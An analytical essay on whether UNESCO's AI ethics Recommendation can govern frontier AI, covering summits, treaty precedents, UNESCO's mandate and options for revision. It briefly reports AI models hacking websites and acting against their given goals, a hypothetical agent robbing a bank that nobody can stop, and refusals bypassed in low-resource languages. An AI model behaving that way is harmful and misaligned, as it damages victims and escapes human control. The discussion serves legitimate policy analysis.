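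Safety advocates were disappointed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". RUSI writes that the safety community had expected a change of priorities but also some respect for the process that began at Bletchley.

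Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, instead praised the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, though they too considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul. The signatories do commend both summits, but they added no safety commitment of their own.

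It does not follow that ethics displaced safety at the Paris summit. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab instead described the summit as a turn towards economic growth in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). CSIS similarly noted that President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI and to promote heavy investment. If ethics had prevailed, its supporters should have been satisfied, but some were not. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute complained that the summit had not gone far enough on inequality, including poorer countries' access to computing power (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

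Commercial and national rivalry therefore explains the outcome better than competition between two groups of reformers. A weaker version of the distraction argument still holds, because the language of inclusion and sustainability let governments publish something respectable while dropping the most demanding subject on the agenda. A text that mentioned only investment would have made the omission more obvious. But governments can cover both subjects in one text when they want to, as they did earlier in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm and also listed fairness, human rights and privacy among the issues to address.

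### Two UNESCO precedents: cloning and doping

UNESCO's record in other fields is long enough to show whether its ethics texts lead to binding rules. The closest parallel to the Recommendation is the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it in November 1997, nine months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Under Article 11, states should not permit practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings". Neither text is legally binding, but the declaration rejects a specific practice, which the Recommendation does not do for frontier AI.

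In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly cited Article 11 when it took up their proposal. UNESCO's text gave the negotiators a starting point. Nearly all governments opposed the birth of cloned babies, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, while Britain and several other countries did not. After more than three years, the General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted another non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

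The genome declaration therefore did not lead to binding global rules. The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against human cloning for signature in January 1998, but as part of its own convention on biomedicine. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning in national law. UNESCO's declaration may have encouraged these bans, though the public reaction to Dolly would have been a strong reason by itself.

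The cloning talks failed because governments agreed on preventing the birth of cloned babies but divided over useful research that relied on a similar technique. A treaty against uncontrollable AI could meet the same difficulty, because the methods that produce dangerous agents also produce valuable ones. Cloning was also an easier case, since hardly anyone stood to make money from cloned babies.

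UNESCO's convention against doping in sport had a better result, but it came about differently. After police found large quantities of banned drugs with a team at the 1998 Tour de France, sports organisations and governments founded the World Anti-Doping Agency in 1999. In 2003 the agency adopted the World Anti-Doping Code, a common set of rules for testing and punishing athletes. Governments could not join the Code because the agency is a private foundation under Swiss law, so they negotiated a treaty through UNESCO to bring their own laws and spending into line with it. The General Conference adopted the International Convention against Doping in Sport in October 2005, and it came into force in February 2007. Almost every country has since joined.

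The anti-doping convention shows that UNESCO can produce a binding treaty fairly quickly, but the treaty did not develop from an ethics declaration. Governments already had a detailed technical standard, a specialised agency and laboratories that could test for banned substances. Like the EU's computing threshold, the convention's list of banned substances shows that binding rules can keep up with changing technology. The list is an annex, and a change to it takes effect unless two-thirds of the member states object.

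UNESCO has an anti-doping convention, but sports organisations enforce the rules, because they can exclude athletes from competition. The World Anti-Doping Code even restricted Olympic bids to countries that had joined the convention. Russia was a member when investigators uncovered its state-run doping programme, and the sanctions that followed came from sports bodies, not UNESCO. AI companies' capability thresholds are the nearest thing frontier AI has to the Code, but each company writes its own, and no organisation can shut a developer out of the market for breaking them.

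## Where does UNESCO's mandate end, and who does the rest?

UNESCO can persuade governments, advise them and bring them together, but it has no authority over companies or laboratories. Under its present rules, it could not shut reckless AI developers out of the market. Other bodies, with very uneven powers, do some of the remaining work on frontier AI. In November 2026, a UN summit in Barbados called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks.

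### What the Constitution allows

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), adopted in November 1945, defines UNESCO's purpose as contributing to peace and security through education, science and culture. It also covers communication, through the related aim of promoting "the free flow of ideas by word and image". UNESCO's Recommendation stays within these limits. Paragraph 1 covers ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", and paragraph 3 lists UNESCO's central domains as education, science, culture, and communication and information.

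UNESCO's mandate limits what it can do about AI risks more than which ones it can discuss. It can discuss almost any civilian AI risk, because frontier AI is a scientific subject and a catastrophe would threaten the peace and security that UNESCO was set up to promote.

| What UNESCO can do | Article | Possible use for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a recommendation by simple majority | IV.4 | Advice to states on keeping AI agents stoppable |
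| Adopt a convention by two-thirds majority | IV.4 | Duties for the states that ratify it |
| Collect reports on what states have done | VIII | A record of which governments can test models |
| Call a conference of states | IV.3 | Talks on the safety of AI research |
| Advise the United Nations | IV.5 | An opinion on testing models in many languages |
| Ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion | V.12 | A legal question about AI research |

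UNESCO's members must submit each new recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and later report on the action they have taken, although following the recommendation is voluntary. A government that had done nothing about frontier models might therefore have to admit this to the other members.

UNESCO has no penalty for states that submit a poor report or none at all. A state can lose its vote in the General Conference for falling about two years behind on its contributions, as the United States did in 2013, but not for ignoring a recommendation.

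UNESCO's Constitution gives it no power to enter a laboratory, test a model, or license or fine a developer. Article I also bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within" its members' domestic jurisdiction. The clause's stated purpose is to protect the diversity of cultures and educational systems, but a government could cite it as a strong reason to refuse an uninvited inspection of an AI company on its territory.

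States can give UNESCO bodies stronger powers by treaty, as they did for world heritage. In 2021, the World Heritage Committee removed Liverpool's waterfront from its list because of new construction there. The city lost prestige, but construction continued. Frontier AI companies do not depend on any comparable honour that UNESCO could withdraw.

Changing the Constitution would be slow. An amendment that creates new obligations for members needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, and then two-thirds of the member states have to accept it. In 1995, the General Conference approved modest amendments on the notice period and contributions of members that leave, but they had still not come into force when UNESCO printed the 2022 edition. Governments would probably take at least as long to accept international inspectors in their AI laboratories.

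### Weapons and sport

Military AI is largely outside UNESCO's field. The Recommendation aims to stimulate the "peaceful use" of AI (paragraph 5), but none of its policy areas deals with armed forces. UNESCO is also a specialised agency, a UN organisation responsible for a particular field, and the International Court of Justice has limited what such agencies can do.

In 1993, the World Health Organization, a UN specialised agency like UNESCO, asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given their effects on health. In 1996, the Court declined to answer by 11 votes to 3. It accepted that the agency could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but not with whether their use was legal, and it ruled that disarmament was the responsibility of the United Nations itself. On the same day, the Court answered a similar question from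 the General Assembly.

By the same reasoning, UNESCO could advise scientists on whether to work on an autonomous weapon, but deciding whether to ban the weapon is outside its mandate. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that in November 2026 they merely extended those talks until 2028.

UNESCO's anti-doping convention shows that members can also interpret its field generously, since few people would think of drug testing in sport as education, science or culture. A text on civilian frontier models would fit more easily, because developing such a model is plainly scientific work. But an army could use the same model to attack an enemy's power network. UNESCO could set standards for the research behind the model, though it would have to leave military use to others.

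### Monitoring without inspectors

The Recommendation's last chapters also leave monitoring to the states. Besides the two assessment tools, UNESCO can develop a method for evaluating whether AI ethics policies work, before and after governments adopt them, and share examples of good practice (paragraph 131).

Paragraph 133 is the most useful of these provisions for frontier AI. It calls for continuous monitoring of AI's effects, "proportionate to the relevant risks", and for evaluations of both private and public providers. Under it, a government could reasonably monitor a model able to disable hospitals much more closely than a hiring program. But the paragraph allows self-evaluation and does not specify who should evaluate a company, so OpenAI could claim to follow it by evaluating itself under its own framework.

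Under paragraph 134, states "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory, among other bodies. An observatory could track near misses at frontier companies, if those companies reported them. But states are under no obligation to create one, because the paragraph only suggests it and the text as a whole is voluntary.

Paragraph 137 limits UNESCO's role. It describes UNESCO as the principal UN agency for promoting the Recommendation, not for governing AI, and says it should respect the mandates of other UN bodies and avoid duplicating their work. Avoiding duplication is sensible because few people are qualified to assess frontier models, and two UN panels would compete for them. But it should not become an excuse for inaction where no other UN body is doing the work.

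Under paragraph 141, the last in the Recommendation, nothing in the text replaces or alters states' obligations under international law, or approves conduct contrary to human rights. A company could not defend a reckless release by citing a completed UNESCO impact assessment, and a government could not use the Recommendation to escape a stricter treaty.

### The American withdrawal

The United States, home to most of the leading frontier developers, is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. It gave notice in July 2025, and under UNESCO's Constitution a notice takes effect at the end of the following year. TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history* reports that the State Department objected to the admission of Palestine, to "divisive social and cultural causes" and to UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. None of these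 objections was about AI, but the last is relevant to the Recommendation, whose values and principles should, under paragraph 9, be in line with those goals.

The withdrawal changes the Recommendation's legal reach only slightly. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the text in 2021, and because the text is voluntary, rejoining in 2023 did not make it binding. When the United States leaves, it will no longer have to report to UNESCO or have a vote on revisions. UNESCO will also take a considerable but not crippling financial loss, since the United States provides about 8% of its annual budget, according to Euronews' *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025).

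American companies must still obey the laws of the countries where they do business. A UNESCO member such as Brazil could turn parts of the Recommendation into law and apply them to an American model on its market. Brazil could do much less about a dangerous test in California, because the company would not yet be selling anything to Brazilians.

The political effect is probably more serious. If UNESCO's members discuss frontier models next year, the government with the most influence over their developers will not be a member, while China will. According to Euronews, the United States rejoined in 2023 partly to counter China's growing influence, after China had become the largest contributor. The US government might therefore dismiss a new UNESCO text on frontier AI as a Chinese project, even if most of the drafting came from elsewhere.

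The United States may rejoin UNESCO, as it did after its two earlier withdrawals. A former member only has to deposit a new document accepting UNESCO's Constitution. But the earlier absences lasted about 19 and 5 years, and even five years would be a long time in the development of frontier models.

### If an AI agent robbed a bank in Barbados

At the November summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country, Berliner Zeitung reports. In such a case, a government like hers would need several kinds of help, each from a different body.

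| Function | Who does it now | With what power |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The UN Scientific Panel | It publishes evidence but gives no orders |
| International discussion | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance | It brings governments together but cannot bind them |
| Model testing | Developers, national AI safety institutes, the European Commission | Institutes often depend on companies' consent; the Commission can demand access |
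| Incident reporting | The EU, California, a channel between the United States and China | Legal duties in the EU and California, none worldwide |
| Binding rules | The EU and national or state legislatures | Fines and, in the EU, removal from the market |
| Emergency response | Companies and national response teams | Control over their own networks |

Before the attack, the Scientific Panel could warn the government of Barbados about the danger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Panel's first report, from July 2026, shows that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities" (Radio Generation, *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). But the Panel has no authority to make a laboratory improve its guardrails.

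The Panel has also published a paper on the value of testing models in local languages. One of its members, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, said models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. They may also be less safe in these languages, according to UA.News' *Генсек ООН Гутерреш закликав обговорити глобальні правила безпеки ШІ*. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English might agree in a language its developer hardly tested. UNESCO knows far more about languages than about hacking, so it could contribute modestly to frontier safety by finding speakers and helping testers write realistic requests.

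The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments can discuss what to do with the evidence. In Geneva in July, Guterres said the Panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue must give the world direction, according to the United Nations. He also credited UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, with years of earlier work. He later said 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in such a discussion. Barbados could bring up its bank there, but the other governments could only express concern.

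Someone should also have tested the agent for hacking ability before it caused harm. The developer usually does this first. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some frontier models before release, but it gets access through agreements with the companies, not a legal power. Other companies might cooperate less with an institute that published harsh findings.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Barbados cannot use these powers, and it would benefit from them only if the company repaired the model for all its customers, not just those in Europe.

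After the attack, the company might have to report it in Europe under the AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Neither law requires the company to tell Barbados. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents and on further talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could matter a great deal, but it doesn't give any other government a right to a warning.

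Barbados could pass its own law to make the laboratory pay, and paragraph 68 of the Recommendation would support it. Collecting the money would be harder. If the laboratory had no office or bank account in Barbados, a court there would probably need help from a court in the laboratory's home country.

During the attack, the bank would depend on its own staff and whatever response team its government could provide. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. No international body has the power to order the laboratory to switch its agent off.

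Mottley also argued that when a government buys an AI product, the contract should let it stop the product whenever it chooses. UNESCO could easily add a question about this right to its ethical impact assessment. The right would protect Barbados from a product its government had bought, but not from an agent attacking from servers in another country.

### The Bridgetown summit

The United Nations and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Shortly beforehand, Mark Leon Goldberg interviewed Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill said the summit was a response to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also said 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September,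 up from almost 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, a political appeal with no firm funding commitments, and did not try to negotiate a treaty. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the call urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also called for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and for regional pools of computer chips that several countries could share.

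Guterres went further than the joint appeal. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, the call from Bridgetown was for states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres also asked them to develop the framework "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". A government could satisfy the first request by attending a meeting, but for the second, outsiders could check whether states had produced a framework by the deadline.

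The framework Guterres proposes would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he wants countries to keep their own systems rather than follow one set of global rules, but to use comparable assessments and the same terms, and to share lessons from serious incidents. With comparable assessments, for example, an official in Nairobi could understand a British institute's test and would not need to repeat it.

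Gill told Goldberg that the framework should also help governments decide how to handle the risks that remain after safety measures, for instance by buying insurance or preparing to cope with an incident. Insurance works quite well for the bank in Barbados but is not suited to a catastrophe.

A year is probably enough time to agree on terms and a basic form for reporting incidents, but it is very little time to create independent oversight. States would have to decide who appoints the overseers, what they may inspect and who pays them. UNESCO's members needed two years to produce a voluntary text that created no inspectors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He said he would recommend that his successor pay special attention to controlling AI, but the successor may have other priorities.

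The larger problem is winning support from the countries that matter most. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and notes that neither had backed some of the most important earlier safety initiatives. Other countries have shown more interest. *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, lists 32 states and the European Commission among the signatories of a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. A rule supported only by countries without frontier companies would still have some value if those countries controlled important markets.

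In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed using that advantage by requiring AI companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eleven people from the AI industry and the leaders of 18 countries had signed the call, dpa-AFX reports. Macron's proposal resembles the rule that keeps athletes who break the doping code out of competitions, and it is one of the few ideas from the summit with a real penalty. It would work best if the EU applied it as a whole, because a company could more easily give up one national market than 27.

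Neither Xinhua's nor dpa-AFX's account mentions a role for UNESCO, but one of the summit's two round tables dealt with access, inclusion, and the representation of languages and cultures, which are UNESCO's usual subjects. There, a minister from the United Arab Emirates spoke about Arabic models and using AI to protect heritage sites, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

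UNESCO could contribute its principles and its readiness assessments to the framework. Guterres wants the framework to be "principles-based", and most governments have already accepted UNESCO's principles, so the drafters would not have to negotiate a new set. The assessments could identify countries that need help with testing and emergency response. UNESCO has no obvious role in overseeing frontier models, which would require engineers and legal access it does not have.

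### Revising the Recommendation

The Recommendation's final provisions contain no procedure for revising it, but UNESCO's members have revised a recommendation before. In November 2021, they decided to update a 1974 recommendation on education for international understanding, peace and human rights. They adopted the new version two years later, in November 2023, adding material on subjects such as digital technology and climate change.

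A revision of the AI text could proceed as follows:

1. The Executive Board, a committee of 58 member states that prepares the General Conference's agenda, puts the proposal on it.
2. The General Conference decides whether it wants a revision.
3. The Director-General prepares a draft and consults the member states.
4. If the General Conference has asked for one, a special committee of technical and legal experts examines the draft. According to UNESCO's regulations for meetings, the chief participants in such a committee represent their governments.
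5. The General Conference adopts the text by a majority vote, although governments would want a much larger majority to give it weight.

The General Conference meets every two years, next in 2027, so a revision that it approved then would probably be ready in 2029. To act sooner, the Executive Board or a third of the member states, about 65 countries, could call an extraordinary session. The closed meeting in Riyadh in September brought together ministers and officials from 60 countries, so getting 65 to support a session is feasible if enough governments care.

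By majority vote, members could amend the existing recommendation to include a duty to ensure that AI agents can be stopped, or to require tests before a company's own staff begin to use a model. But governments that dislike the current provisions on gender or surveillance could use the same negotiations to weaken them. A separate recommendation on frontier models would avoid this risk. UNESCO's members took that approach with neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the brain), adopting a recommendation on its ethics in November 2025, two years after asking for one.

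*UNIVERSAL AI DECLARATION OF HUMAN RIGHTS*, a small Action Network petition from a coalition of artists, scientists and educators, asks UNESCO to speed up its work on AI because a roadmap to 2030 may be too slow. It offers the coalition's own declaration as a complement to the existing framework. The coalition has a good point about speed, but a petition cannot start the formal procedure, so its supporters would need to persuade a government to take it up.

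### Guidance on frontier models

UNESCO could publish guidance without member states having to reopen the Recommendation. Under its regulations for meetings, the Director-General can convene a committee of experts as part of the approved programme and budget, and then decides what to do with their advice. UNESCO produced its 2023 paper on foundation models about half a year after the release of ChatGPT, so a paper on AI agents could appear well before 2029.

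The guidance could explain how existing paragraphs apply to frontier models. It could specify that the final human decision in paragraph 26 requires a tested way to stop an agent, and that the safety standards in paragraph 64 include capability thresholds. The petition's offer of a complementary text is closer to this option than to a revision.

For this work, UNESCO would need to recruit people who understand frontier models just as it loses American funding. The Director-General may accept gifts from governments and private institutions (Article IX), so a government such as Norway's could fund a few specialists. Funding from an AI company would be harder to justify, because the company would have an interest in UNESCO giving mild advice.

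Expert guidance also has less authority than a text negotiated by states. A government could reject the suggested reading of paragraph 26 because it never agreed to that reading. This would matter little to a ministry that wants to act but does not know how.

### A treaty from elsewhere

The strongest option is a treaty that uses some of the Recommendation's principles and adds enforceable rules about dangerous models. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called for something similar in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025. They wanted governments to agree on limits for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, the governments at Bridgetown were still being asked to begin discussions. According to HeadTopics, Gill has described Guterres's framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation.

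A treaty would need an agreed description of dangerous capabilities, inspectors with access to models, and consequences for states or companies that broke the rules. The Recommendation provides none of these, but it could provide the treaty's opening principles, particularly that people remain responsible for what AI systems do and that all countries deserve protection from harm.

UNESCO could host the negotiations, since its General Conference can call a conference of states to adopt an international agreement. It would have to consult the United Nations first, because AI safety also falls within the UN's competence. But the United States will soon be outside UNESCO, so the UN General Assembly is the better place to negotiate. Both of the main frontier AI countries have a seat there, although nobody could make either of them sign.
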